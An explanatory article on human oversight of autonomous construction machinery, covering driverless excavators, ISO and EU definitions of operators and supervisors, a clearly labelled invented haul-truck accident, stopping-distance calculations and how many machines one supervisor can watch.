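# Human oversight and accountability for automated safety decisions on construction sites

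## What computers decide on job sites today

Human oversight of automated safety decisions on construction sites means that a person can watch, correct or stop the software that now runs some of the machines and alarms there. Accountability concerns who must explain such a decision, and bear its consequences, when it injures someone. A "decision" here is any choice a program makes among possible actions without a person's approval, such as whether an excavator's computer swings the bucket left or right, or whether a camera system raises an alarm.

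Software is now taking over the controls of excavators, along with the driver's job of watching the surroundings while digging. Supporters of the change point to the danger of the work and to a shortage of drivers, since an excavator takes five years or more to master. Bedrock Robotics (2026), an American company that automates excavators, cites figures that put construction workers at 7.5% of the workforce and 20% of workplace deaths. Mines have run driverless trucks for far longer, and much of the operating experience with driverless machines comes from them.

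### The people on a site

Several companies share a construction site for months or years and then leave. The client commissions and pays for the work. The principal contractor plans, manages and coordinates the construction phase, and a site manager runs the site from day to day. Subcontractors do parts of the job, such as earthmoving or surveying, and send their own people, some of whom come for a single morning. Many of the machines are rented from an equipment hirer. Automation adds a software supplier, which writes the programs that drive a machine and can change them after delivery, and a supervisor, who oversees an autonomous machine without driving it. Machine standards use "operator" more widely, for anyone who can bring the machine to a safe stop.

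One firm can hold two of these roles. Built Robotics, a San Francisco company that turns excavators into trenching robots, rents out its kit or leases machines with the kit already installed, according to Whisner's *Built Robotics Raises $64M to Transform Excavators into Robots*. A contractor's software supplier may therefore also lease it the machine. There can also be several companies in the chain. Built's machines drive piles for a Louisiana solar project that will help power a Meta data centre, but Built is not Meta's direct contractor, according to the Indonesian newspaper JawaPos in *Robot Konstruksi Otonom Percepat Pembangunan Infrastruktur Surya Penopang Data Center AI* (2026).

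The degree of human involvement varies from one decision to the next. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action or performs part of it, as when an excavator waits for somebody to press start. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when nobody is watching, or when nobody could step in before the action takes effect. Within a minute, a single excavator can have a human in the loop when it starts, on the loop while a supervisor watches it dig, and out of the loop when its computer stops it for a pedestrian nobody has noticed, so a single label for the whole machine is not very informative.

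### Four kinds of decision

The most visible decisions that contractors hand over to computers are whether a machine digs, travels, swings or stops. The computer uses satellite positioning, camera images, often radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and a design file that gives the shape of the hole. It chooses a path for the bucket or wheels and classifies obstacles as people, vehicles or heaps of soil. Most of the recent news is about excavators, though Caterpillar has automated quarry trucks and Crewline has automated a roller. A wrong choice can injure people directly, because the machine may run over someone the software classified as soil, swing its counterweight into a worker behind it, or cut a gas pipe missing from the design file.

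Factories have established ways of protecting people from robots. *Transforming Construction*, from the US public health agency CDC, lists several, including stopping the robot when a person is near, adjusting its speed to the person's distance and limiting its force. It adds that these methods are harder to apply on construction sites. A site's layout changes every day, and the force an excavator needs to dig is enough to injure someone.

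Where several machines work together, software can also coordinate them. It uses each machine's position, load and task to choose which truck goes to the excavator next, which one waits and which has the right of way. Even when every machine follows its own program, someone can be hurt if one system sends a truck down a road that another has just shown as clear for people on foot. Ian de Dobbelaere, a manager at the machine maker Komatsu, says machine data is often confined to single controllers or one brand's platform. ForConstructionPros' *Rethinking Construction Safety in the Age of Robotics and Physical AI* predicts that coordination will get harder as sites add robots from more manufacturers with different communication systems. In construction, coordinating driverless earthmoving machines is still largely a plan.

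Monitoring systems detect people and hazards but don't control the machine. They use camera images or signals from tags that workers wear to decide whether to raise a warning and whom to warn. Gravis Robotics, a Swiss company, sells one that runs on a tablet in the cab and warns the driver when a person enters the work zone, while the driver keeps the controls, according to Power Progress' *Gravis Robotics brings Physical AI to construction* (2026). Errors in these systems can lead to injury by affecting what the driver does. A driver who hears no alarm may swing the boom because he assumes nobody is there, or he may ignore a real alarm after hearing many false ones.

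Planning and paperwork software poses a less obvious danger. It reads drawings, soil logs and schedules, and produces an order of works, a delivery plan or a draft risk assessment. Its errors reach people days later. A schedule might send a crew into a trench before anyone has installed the shoring, the bracing that keeps the walls from caving in, and everyone who handles the schedule may assume someone else has checked it. Troy Dahlin, a vice president at the surveying-equipment maker Leica Geosystems, sells technology to contractors, yet he complains in Construction Equipment's *How Close Is Construction to Fully Autonomous Jobsites?* that people already take what AI says "as gospel truth".

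### Built Robotics' trenching excavator

*Artificial intelligence-based vehicular automation fitted to excavators to automate trenching*, a 2023 case study from the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), describes in detail how people work with a driverless excavator. It does not name the company, but the description closely fits Built Robotics. It covers an American start-up founded in 2016, an add-on kit for trenching, eight safety measures and a training set of 1.7 million pedestrians. The last two figures also appear on Built Robotics' safety page, *A Blueprint for Zero Accidents*.

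A solar farm needs many long, narrow trenches for buried cable, and digging them is tedious. When an autonomous excavator does the work, a trained operator first decides where the trench runs and uploads a file with its depth, grade and other details. The operator then sets GPS points on a screen to form a geofence, a virtual boundary that confines the excavator to its working area. Tape or physical barriers mark the same area for people on site. Autonomous operation cannot begin until a person starts both the excavator and the digging.

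Once the excavator is digging, the operator may sit in the cab or watch from elsewhere. From a remote interface, the operator can switch from autonomous mode to remote control at any moment or disable the robotic computer. The machine has emergency stops, and there are wireless ones around the site, which Whisner says have a range of 546 yards (about 500 metres).

The computer also stops the excavator without any human command. When the cameras detect a person inside the safety zone, the software classifies the obstacle in less than a second, warns the operator and pauses the machine until it is safe to resume. A fault in the machine's self-monitoring also stops it. EU-OSHA does not say whether a person or the program judges that digging can safely resume, which affects the safety of anyone who has stepped behind the machine during the pause.

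The case study's conclusion that human operators stay in control at all times is fair only for starting, fencing and stopping the machine. The same study notes that an operator in remote mode can "disengage as needed", and an operator who has disengaged controls very little. Whisner's list of the eight safety layers supports this. The tape, lights, signs and both kinds of stop button protect people only if someone notices or presses them, so a distracted worker depends on the geofence, cameras and radar, which work whether or not anyone is paying attention.

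The supplier's training course for operators takes two to three weeks and ends in a certificate. Everyone else who joins the site gets a safety orientation that covers the excavator and its invisible boundary. In cities, where old pipes run underground, contractors still rely on human drivers who can feel the resistance of a water line before breaking it. The supplier was also considering on-screen planning reminders, for example to put in walls once a trench is deeper than five feet.

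Built Robotics claims no robot-related safety incidents in more than 25,000 hours and 25 commercial deployments. EU-OSHA also reports that the company knew of no incidents, but its researchers relied on interviews with people from the company, up to five for each case study. Outsiders have therefore recorded the procedures, but the safety record is still the company's own. The hours are also too few to rule out a serious risk of death, since 25,000 hours is roughly twelve years of full-time work for one person.

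The machines now do heavier work. On the Louisiana solar project, about ten of them do more than half of the pile driving, with a capacity of nearly 1,000 steel piles a day, according to JawaPos, citing a July 2026 Business Insider report. In June, Built Robotics (2026) announced joint research with a University of Pennsylvania laboratory on detecting people and keeping them safe. The laboratory's head, Rahul Mangharam, said the basic difficulty is the gap between validation in controlled environments and performance in operation.

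### Bedrock Robotics' empty cabs

Former engineers of the robotaxi company Waymo founded Bedrock Robotics in 2024. Its Bedrock Operator kit adds sensors and a computer to an ordinary excavator. Xataka's *Una empresa está creando el Tesla de las excavadoras* lists the inputs as lidar, GPS and motion sensors. A machine-learning model uses those readings to perceive the surroundings, plan a motion and carry it out. A site manager sets the initial plan, and after that nobody approves the individual cuts. If a person or an unauthorised object comes too close, the excavator stops until the area is clear.

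Bedrock Robotics tested its autonomous excavators on active sites for about a year with people supervising. In early 2026 Trey Taparauskas, who runs the Texas contractor Champion Site Prep, said that human operators were still supervising the machines while the software learned, according to El País' *Startup que convierte máquinas de construcción en autónomas con inteligencia artificial*, a New York Times report in Spanish. Then, on 17 August, Bedrock announced that its excavators were working fully autonomously for customers at a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt Construction, on Champion's earthworks in Texas, and on a 1.2-million-cubic-yard project with Zachry Construction. The announcement does not include how much the driverless machines had dug, how many there were or how many hours they had run.

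Kevin Peterson, Bedrock's technology chief, told Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, that the work so far was rough earthmoving, such as clearing ground and preparing for foundations. Bedrock was then deploying only new machines that it had equipped and tested at its headquarters, although the announcement advertises same-day conversion of a contractor's existing fleet. Teams of machines working together, such as an excavator with a bulldozer, a truck and a grader, were still to come.

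Xataka reported in October that a human still supervises Bedrock's excavators when the cab is empty, and intervenes when he or she sees fit. Peterson said the system checks its own progress and signals for help if it gets stuck. The company referred to a "person in the loop", but that term implies more human involvement than Bedrock described. A person who watches and steps in while the excavator digs without needing approval is "on the loop". The announcement does not give the number of excavators one such person watches, or the person's location.

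Bedrock's boldest safety claim is that its machines can work alongside other equipment without any operational barriers, whereas Built's system has tape and a geofence. Washington State L&I (2019), the state's labour department, tells workers in a hazard alert on demolition robots to stay out of the risk zone until the machine is in emergency stop or has no power. The comparison is loose, since a person directs a demolition robot by remote control. Still, Bedrock relies on a detector that has to work every time instead of the distance that the alert requires.

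Little of this has independent confirmation. *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) reported that the cabs were empty, but attributed the account to the company. Named contractors have put their reputations behind the deployments, which is some evidence, but they are also customers who helped develop the product. Investors were confident enough to invest $600 million in October at a valuation of $4.1 billion, *Bedrock Robotics digs up $600M in new funding* (Thibault, 2026) reported. After that round, NDTV Profit's *Two Years After It Started, Self-Driving Excavators Venture Bedrock Robotics* listed the same three sites as in August, with the Arizona contractor Haydon as a new partner.

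### How far most sites are from this

Surveys can make the change look more complete than it is. The trade magazine Contractor reports that 79% of contractors surveyed by the research firm BuiltWorlds used robots on site in 2026, up from 29% a year earlier. That figure includes all types of robots, and 32% of respondents had only piloted robotics on at least one project. The robots contractors tried most came from Dusty Robotics, whose machines print floor layouts and can cause a wall to be put in the wrong place but will not crush anyone.

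Dahlin guesses in Construction Equipment, without giving a method, that "perhaps 5 percent" of the jobsite is autonomous today, and says 40 to 50% would be a good goal for the next ten years. De Dobbelaere wrote around the turn of the year that fully autonomous machines were "not yet a reality". That is no longer true if Bedrock's announcement is accurate. De Dobbelaere also wrote that advanced machines often arrive on sites whose planning and data are still basic, which is probably still the case. On most sites a person still sits in the excavator, and the software nearby prints, measures or warns.

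### An invented accident

The following case is invented. It has the features that make responsibility hard to settle, and no real company or person stands behind it.

A principal contractor hires four driverless trucks to carry soil from an excavation to a stockpile. They run in an autonomous operating zone, a part of the site set aside for machines in autonomous mode. A fence keeps people out. One supervisor watches all four on screens in a site cabin and can stop any of them.

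The software supplier installs an update overnight. Before the update, a truck stopped whenever its sensors detected something that might be a person. The contractor had complained of lost hours because the trucks were stopping for dust and loose sheeting. After the update, a truck that makes an uncertain detection slows down but keeps moving until the software confirms a person or dismisses the object.

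The same morning, the site manager moves a length of the fence to make room for a crane. The trucks' digital map still has the old boundary, so a strip that now looks like open site is still part of the zone. A subcontractor's surveyor crosses the strip to check a level. A truck comes round the stockpile and slows when its software registers an uncertain object. The supervisor is busy with another truck that has halted at the far end of the site. The first truck strikes the surveyor and breaks her pelvis.

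The supplier had described the change in a note to the equipment hirer, which did not pass it on. The site manager had not told the supervisor about the fence.

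## Operators, supervisors and what "in the loop" means

The supervisor in the invented accident can stop any of the four trucks but drives none of them. The name for such a person matters because it affects what training the person needs, what the controls should allow and who has to act when a machine is in trouble. Most of the vocabulary comes from two documents. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2025), or ISO 7334, is a short set of definitions from the International Organization for Standardization. It contains no requirements; safety requirements for autonomous machines are in a separate standard, *Earth moving machinery and mining*, from BSI, the British standards body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, is a law that binds the manufacturers of machines sold in the EU. ISO 7334 and the Machinery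 Regulation both use the term "supervisor", but they give that person different powers.

### Automation and autonomy

ISO 7334 distinguishes automation from autonomy by who interacts with the machine. In both cases the control system works by automatic means, but an operator interacts with an automated machine, whereas only a supervisor may interact with an autonomous one, and only to a limited extent. The sophistication of the software doesn't matter. A roller that compacts a rectangle of soil by itself is autonomous, while an excavator with much more sophisticated software is automated rather than autonomous if someone has to work the controls for part of the cut.

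TRL's *Connected and Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework*, which England's road operator National Highways commissioned, uses different definitions. Automation means giving a human task to a machine, and autonomy means that a system can collect its own information, make its own decisions and carry them out. TRL concedes that much "autonomous plant" (plant is the British word for construction machinery) would be better called automated, because it works within fixed limits and often together with other machines. A contractor who reads "autonomous" in a brochure therefore can't tell whether anyone has to stay with the machine. ISO's usage is more helpful for questions of oversight because it depends on whether an operator has anything to do while the machine works, which a site manager can check.

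ISO defines an operator as an authorised person who knows the risks and performs all or part of the machine's work and its fallback, which is the action that brings the machine to a minimum risk condition. The operator may sit in the machine or work remotely. ISO's "supervisor of autonomous system" is an authorised person who oversees the system, controls the machine only indirectly and does not perform fallback, even though they might look at the same screens as a remote operator.

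ISO also defines terms for people who have no part in running the machine. A co-worker is an authorised person who works near it and knows its hazards. A bystander has little or no awareness of those hazards and no training. The injured surveyor is hard to classify because authorisation applies to specific tasks at specific locations. She was a co-worker on the open site, but when she crossed the strip where the fence had stood, she entered an area where she was not authorised to be and had no way of knowing it.

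### The levels, and what a person does at each

ISO assigns levels of automation and autonomy to the tasks a machine performs, so one machine can have several levels. For a bulldozer, travelling and ripping hard ground are separate "use cases". The same control system can have features at different levels, each with its own operating conditions. "A level 4 excavator" is shorthand for an excavator with at least one level 4 feature.

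At levels 1 to 3 the operator keeps "the ultimate responsibility for safe operation", even while an assistance feature is dealing with a hazard. At level 4 the machine performs the fallback instead of the operator. ISO's example is a truck that, after a system failure, drives off an active haul road before it stops. The same change occurs between levels 3 and 4 of the scale for road vehicles written by SAE, an American engineering society. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* explains that at level 3 of that scale a user must be ready to respond when the system requests help, while at level 4 the system performs the fallback itself, within a limited set of conditions.

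The Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM), a North American trade group, describes the person's job at each level of autonomy in *Levels of Autonomy for Non-Road Equipment* (2025). Its scale is separate from ISO's and uses "operator" throughout, even for people ISO would call supervisors.

| AEM level | What the person does | Construction example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual operation | Manages every function and does all the watching | Basic excavator |
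| 1, assisted operation | Manages most functions and does all the watching | 2D or 3D machine guidance |
| 2, partial automation | Manages fewer than half the functions, oversees all of them and does all the watching | Grade control with automatic steering |
| 3, conditional automation | Actively supervises every function, on board or remotely, and has to start and complete the task | Remote excavator operation |
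| 4, supervised autonomy | Supervises passively and acts when the machine needs help | Autonomous soil compaction |
| 5, unsupervised autonomy | Need not supervise for the task to be completed | Autonomous haul truck |

The table is clearer about people than about machines. AEM separates levels 1 and 2 by whether the machine manages less or more than half of its functions. This treats all functions as equal, so a machine could manage nine functions out of ten and still leave braking to the person. Some of the examples also fit their levels loosely. AEM's *Guidance Document Clears Up Ambiguity Around Non-Road Equipment Autonomy* describes 3D guidance as a map on a cab display that shows how much soil to cut or fill. The driver keeps full control of the machine, so by that description the display doesn't automate any of its movements.

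The boundary between levels 3 and 4 depends on whether supervision is active or passive, a distinction that is hard to apply to Built Robotics' trenching excavator. A person has to upload the trench and start the digging, as at level 3, but may then disengage while the excavator works, which only level 4 allows. If the contractor told its operators to watch the machine, the excavator would move down a level with no change to its software. Bedrock Robotics' machines, which signal for help when they get stuck, fit level 4 better.

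Warning systems leave all of the responsibility with the operator. ISO 21815-3, *Earth-moving machinery* (2023), a standard on collision warning and avoidance, describes the system as an aid to the operator, who remains responsible for safe operation. This is reasonable when the alarm adds to what the operator can see, but it is a heavy burden when a camera covering a blind spot misses someone, because the operator has no other way of knowing that the person is there.

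### Getting a machine out of trouble

ISO defines a minimum risk condition as an operating state "where risk is at an acceptable level", so somebody has to decide what is acceptable. Despite the name, it does not have to be the safest state possible. Stopping the machine does not always achieve it. A truck that stops in the middle of a haul road may be struck by the next one, which is why the truck in ISO's example leaves the road first. If an excavator stops with a loaded bucket above people in a trench, they are still at risk from the load.

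Fallback can also include continuing the work, provided the hazard has been mitigated. EU-OSHA left open who judges that Built's excavator can resume digging after it pauses for a pedestrian. Under ISO's definitions, that judgement is plausibly part of the fallback. If so, the person who gives the all-clear is doing an operator's job, even if his employer thinks of him as someone who presses "continue", and ISO expects him to know the risks as an operator would.

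Whether a machine needs its fallback depends on the conditions around it, which ISO divides into three sets. The operational design domain covers the conditions in which the manufacturer designed the machine or feature to operate. The target operational domain covers the worksite conditions it is expected to meet. The current operational domain covers the present conditions immediately around the machine. TRL's examples include weather and terrain, as well as digital conditions such as a satellite signal or a mobile network.

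Comparing these sets of conditions shows what kind of mistake someone has made. If the expected conditions fall outside the designed ones, the contractor has chosen the wrong machine for the site, which a competent planner can discover before delivery. If a site was suitable on Monday and fog arrives on Tuesday, the plan may have been sound, but conditions are now outside the design domain, and the machine or a person has to notice the fog for the machine to use its fallback.

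Suppose the manufacturer in the invented accident designed the trucks to run only where a fence keeps people out. The site met that condition as planned, but stopped meeting it when the site manager moved the fence. Every truck was then working outside its design domain, and no fallback began because neither the software nor the supervisor had the information needed to trigger one.

A level means little without these conditions. TRL points out that an airport shuttle on one fixed route and a robotaxi that can reach any address within an area can both be level 4. It therefore recommends stating a machine's design domain along with its level. This matters in construction because cranes, fences and stockpiles may move from one week to the next.

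### The supervisor in European law

Annex III of the European Union's regulation sets out the safety requirements for manufacturers. It calls mobile machinery autonomous if, in one of its modes, all its essential safety functions work throughout its travel and working area "without permanent interaction of an operator". A safety function is one whose failure could increase the risk of injury, such as stopping for a detected person. The supervisor oversees the machine through a "supervisory function", a device that receives information or alerts and sends limited orders. This surveillance is remote and "non permanent", so the supervisor is not expected to watch all the time.

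The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. Someone who takes over its movements by remote control, for example to guide the bucket around a pipe, is a driver under the regulation, and different rules apply. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. The operator of Built's excavator can switch from autonomous mode to remote control at any moment, and in Europe would then change from supervisor to driver.

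The supervisory function may allow those orders only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. "Indirectly" presumably includes cameras. This rule makes sense for starting a machine, because nobody should start a twenty-tonne machine without seeing the area around it. Applied literally to stopping, however, the rule would disable the remote stop when the supervisor's picture freezes, which is when it might be needed. A sensible manufacturer would make the machine stop by itself when the picture fails and provide an emergency stop that doesn't depend on the screen.

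The regulation also sets a high standard for the information the supervisor receives. It must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning, and alert the supervisor to present or impending dangerous situations that require intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless its supervisory function is active. A working screen in an empty cabin would satisfy this requirement, because it covers the device and leaves others to ensure that the supervisor is paying attention. Section 3.2.4, which contains these rules, applies only "where relevant" and does not limit how many machines one person may supervise.

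Because the supervisor may be looking elsewhere, the regulation relies mainly on protection in and around the machine. The control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when the supervisor is giving orders. A supervisor who presses start should therefore be unable to override the machine's stop for a pedestrian. The machine must also work in an enclosed zone edged with guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles, or both if the risk assessment requires it.

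Bedrock's excavators, which work without barriers, could comply only through detection. Built's geofence would probably not count as an enclosure, since it confines the excavator but doesn't stop people from entering, and warning tape is easy to step over. In the invented accident, the moved fence had weakened the enclosure and the software update had weakened the response to detections.

### Is a supervisor with a stop button an operator?

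Under a note to ISO's definition of an operator, people who can cause the machine to achieve the minimum risk condition are considered operators. The European supervisor can order a machine into a safe position and a safe state. On a plain reading of the note, that supervisor is an operator, although ISO's definition of a supervisor excludes performing fallback.

One way to reconcile the two is to say that the supervisor only requests the fallback and the machine performs it. This fits the idea of indirect control and accurately describes a truck that receives a "go to safe position" order and finds its own way off the road. But the note refers to *causing* the machine to reach the minimum risk condition, and pressing the button does cause it. A better test is whether the button reliably leads to a safe state. If it only stops a truck where it is, and that place is an active haul road, the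 supervisor cannot bring about the minimum risk condition and the note does not apply. Under this test, the four-truck supervisor could be an operator on a quiet stretch of the route and a supervisor on a busy one, which makes the distinction hard to use in a job description.

Calling a supervisor an operator does not change whether the truck is autonomous. An unused stop button is not operator interaction, so the truck remains autonomous until someone presses the button. The label also does not give a level 4 supervisor ultimate responsibility under ISO's note, because the note's sentence on that responsibility covers levels 1 to 3. The label does matter for training, because ISO assumes that an operator is trained, qualified and authorised. A contractor that gives supervisors the power to put machines into a safe state should train them for it, whatever their title.

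It is harder to say whether a labourer who carries one of Built's wireless emergency stops is an operator. If pressing the stop makes the excavator safe, the labourer meets the note's test of capability. But the main definition also requires an operator to be authorised, to perform part of the work and fallback, and to know the risks. The note has to be read within those limits, because if capability were enough, a child who wandered onto the site and could reach a red button would be an operator, and ISO expressly lists children among bystanders.

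On that reading, the labourer is an operator if the contractor has assigned him to watch the excavator, explained its hazards and shown him what the button does. Otherwise he is a co-worker with a stop button. In either case, he is a supervisor in the European sense only if someone has made him responsible for supervision. A site plan that relies on him to stop the machine must actually make him an operator. If it doesn't, the button is still useful, but the machine's fallback must work without him.

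### One plan and thousands of movements

Driverless construction already involves approving work in advance. Material published by Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare describes converted excavators and other heavy machines that follow preplanned procedures and schedules in areas laid out to keep people and machines apart. They dig, load, haul, spread and compact soil on large projects such as dams and tunnels, sometimes with several machines working together.

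Suppose that an engineer approves such a plan at seven in the morning and goes to another site. An excavator that fills a bucket every 30 seconds completes 960 cycles in eight hours. If each cycle uses the boom, arm, bucket and swing once, that makes 3,840 movements, and the engineer has seen none of them. Under ISO's definition she isn't the operator, even though she set the work in motion. She neither performs the digging nor gets the machine out of trouble, and by noon she couldn't stop it. She isn't the supervisor either, unless she has that duty and the means to carry it out from where she is.

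The engineer still has a real role, which TRL's framework describes better than a job title does. The framework divides any task into observing, understanding, deciding and acting, and treats responsibility and fallback separately. This cycle runs on several timescales, from the strategy for the whole job, through the tactics for each part, to second-by-second control. The engineer decides the strategy. The software decides where the next bucketful comes from and how the boom gets there. A colleague in the cabin may watch the tactics and be able to stop them.

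The phrase "human in the loop" is ambiguous because it does not specify which of these cycles includes a human. The engineer was in the loop for the plan but not for any of the 3,840 movements. If nobody takes over supervision when she leaves, the excavator has no human fallback, even though its plan has a human author and was approved at seven o'clock.

### Four ways to approve or review

A person's power over a machine's decision depends on when the person's judgement comes and on what happens if the person does nothing. In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank set out the possibilities for a single decision in a ten-step scale, which TRL reproduces. At step 1 the computer offers no help, and at step 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. Steps 5 to 7 matter most for building sites. At step 5 the computer acts if a person approves, at step 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before it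 acts, and at step 7 it acts and then informs the person. The scale has no separate step for approving a plan because a plan covers many decisions at once.

Approving a plan lets a person prevent mistakes that are visible beforehand. The engineer can reject a haul route that crosses a footpath, or a trench that runs through a gas pipe marked on the drawings, but the plan won't show her an unmarked pipe or a surveyor who arrives at ten. Her approval can also become outdated when the site changes. Checking the trucks' map against the ground after the fence moved would probably have prevented the hypothetical accident, but the same check an hour earlier would have found nothing wrong.

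When a person must approve each action, the machine waits for an answer, so an inattentive approver only delays the work. If the truck had stopped at the uncertain object and asked whether to proceed, the supervisor could have looked at the camera, seen the surveyor and refused. But four trucks that each ask ten times an hour produce a question every 90 seconds, and the contractor in the example was already complaining about lost hours. Approval also helps only if the screen shows enough detail for the supervisor to distinguish a person from a loose sheet of plastic. An emergency stop should never require approval, because waiting is dangerous. The Machinery Regulation rules out such a wait by requiring the control system to perform its safety functions on its own.

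A veto reverses the default, so the system acts unless a person objects. The person can prevent an action only if they notice it, recognise it as wrong and cancel it in time, which makes reaction time critical. In Sheridan and Verplank's version, the computer gives the person a set period before it acts. A truck could send the message "uncertain object ahead, proceeding in ten seconds". An ordinary stop button offers less protection, because the person gets no warning and has to interrupt the action after it has begun. The four-truck supervisor had only a stop button, and nothing drew attention to the truck that was about to need stopping.

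Reviewing an action afterwards can prevent future injuries if the reviewer gets the information. At step 7 of the scale the computer always informs the person, at step 8 only if asked, and at step 9 only if it decides to. A log of every uncertain object that the updated trucks drove towards could have revealed the danger during a trial in an empty yard, but it was of little use to a surveyor who crossed the strip on the first morning.

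Human review is much more effective for planning software than for moving trucks, because planning errors take longer to reach people. Reviewing a truck's decisions in the evening would be too late to prevent harm that day, but a foreman who reads the next day's schedule that evening can still keep a crew out of an unshored trench.

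## Whether a supervisor can intervene in time

A stop button protects the surveyor only if the supervisor notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, has the authority to act, has a control that works, and uses it while the truck still has room to stop. If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person searches for cues that point to a risk. The cues must be accessible, observable and timely, and the person must pick them out from everything else. In the invented accident, the software's uncertain detection was such a cue, but it did not trigger an alert on the supervisor's screens. Even a supervisor who saw the truck slow down might have thought it was approaching a bend.

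A supervisor can have less authority in practice than on paper. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) allows for an overseer who passes the intervention on to someone else. If the supervisor has to ring the site manager before halting a truck, the call may take too long to prevent an accident. A contractor who complains about every lost hour can also discourage a supervisor from stopping trucks on a suspicion, even if the job description permits it.

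The supervisor also has to stop the right machine. If four trucks each have their own stop button, the supervisor must choose the correct one under pressure. A single button that stops all four removes that choice, but the three trucks that were doing no harm lose a few minutes' work.

### Stopping distance

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a truck travels at 5 metres per second (18 km/h), brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and sends the supervisor an alert as soon as it detects the surveyor. The supervisor takes two seconds to turn to the correct screen and three more to recognise a person and press stop. The signal takes half a second to reach the truck.

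At its full speed of 5 m/s, the truck travels 27.5 m in those 5.5 seconds. Braking takes another 6.25 m (the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 25 ÷ 4), so the truck needs about 34 m to stop. If the truck's own computer detects the surveyor and applies the brakes within half a second, it needs about 9 m. Only the automatic braking would stop the truck before it reached a surveyor standing 20 m ahead.

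| Who stops the truck | Speed | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, after 5.5 s | 5 m/s | 27.5 m | 6.25 m | about 34 m |
| On-board computer, after 0.5 s | 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 6.25 m | about 9 m |
| Supervisor, after 5.5 s | 2 m/s | 11 m | 1 m | 12 m |
| On-board computer, after 0.5 s | 2 m/s | 1 m | 1 m | 2 m |

When the supervisor stops the truck from full speed, it covers four fifths of its stopping distance during the delay before it brakes. Brakes twice as strong would save only about 3 m, while reacting one second faster would save 5 m. Speed matters even more, and because the truck in the invented accident had slowed, an alerted supervisor would have had a fair chance of stopping it in time.

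An allowance of 5.5 seconds is probably not pessimistic for someone who is busy. Chang et al. (2025) asked 105 students with construction backgrounds to lay bricks in mixed reality, which combines real objects with a virtual site, while virtual drones flew towards them. The students took an average of 13.3 seconds to look at an approaching drone, or 7.3 seconds when an AI assistant announced its type and direction. These times show how long a person with other work can take just to look up. They don't measure a supervisor's reaction to an emergency, because the students were laying bricks and the drones were on routine flights.

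In *Ironies of Automation*, a much-cited paper on people who supervise automated plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) argues that a failure that develops within a few seconds must have a reliable automatic response, however much it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argues, nobody should build the plant. By this rule, a truck on a construction site that cannot reliably stop for people by itself should not work in the same area as them, however attentive its supervisor.

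*Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests another option, which is to reduce the speed or scope of the automation until people can keep up. The example truck would have to travel at about 2.5 m/s, half its normal speed, for the supervisor to stop it within 15 m. A contractor who hired driverless trucks to save time is unlikely to accept that speed for a whole shift, though it might be reasonable near a footpath.

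A supervisor can help more when the danger is further away. If a camera shows someone walking towards the haul road 100 m ahead of the truck, the truck doesn't need to brake for almost 19 seconds. That is enough time for the supervisor to look twice, and perhaps to call the person on the radio.

### How many machines one person can watch

The 5.5-second figure also applies only if the supervisor is free when the alert sounds. Suppose, again for illustration, that each of the four trucks needs six interventions an hour and that each intervention lasts a minute. The supervisor is then busy for 24 minutes of every hour, or 40% of the time. If the alerts arrive at random, about 40% of them, or nearly ten an hour, will sound while the supervisor is occupied with another truck.

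If the supervisor deals with alerts in turn, standard queueing theory gives an average delay of about 50 seconds for those that have to wait. A truck at 5 m/s travels 250 m in that time. The supervisor can set aside routine work for an urgent alert, but only if that alert looks different from the others.

Alert waiting times grow faster than the supervisor's workload. With seven trucks, the supervisor is busy 70% of the time, and the average wait across all alerts rises from 20 seconds to 70 seconds. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance deteriorated significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time.

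Robotics researchers use a formula called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can handle. Olsen and Goodrich base it on two quantities in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is roughly how long a person needs to restore that performance.

Fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

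Each truck in the example runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, so the fan-out is (9 + 1) ÷ 1 = 10. Ten trucks would take up all of a supervisor's time. The formula therefore gives an upper limit, which a supervisor could reach only by never resting and only if the trucks needed attention exactly one after another.

It also assumes that the machines are alike and independent, and that the person knows at once which one needs help. Trucks on a haul road are not independent, because a stopped truck blocks those behind it. Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge that a crowded work area can make extra robots useless, that people can remember the state of only a few machines at a time, and that a user who distrusts a robot will step in sooner than necessary.

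The definition of "performance" is a bigger problem for safety. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, it is the robot's speed towards its goal, and they warn that a robot can score well while heading into a dead end. A truck driving quickly towards the stockpile would also score well, even with a surveyor in its path. Fan-out estimates how many machines one person can keep working, which may be far more than that person can keep safe.

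Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula for waiting. They added the time a vehicle waits for attention to the interaction time:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the trucks in the example waited two minutes on average, the answer would fall from ten to 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1 = 4. Part of the wait is queueing, and the rest is the time the operator takes to realise that a vehicle needs help, which can range from seconds to minutes.

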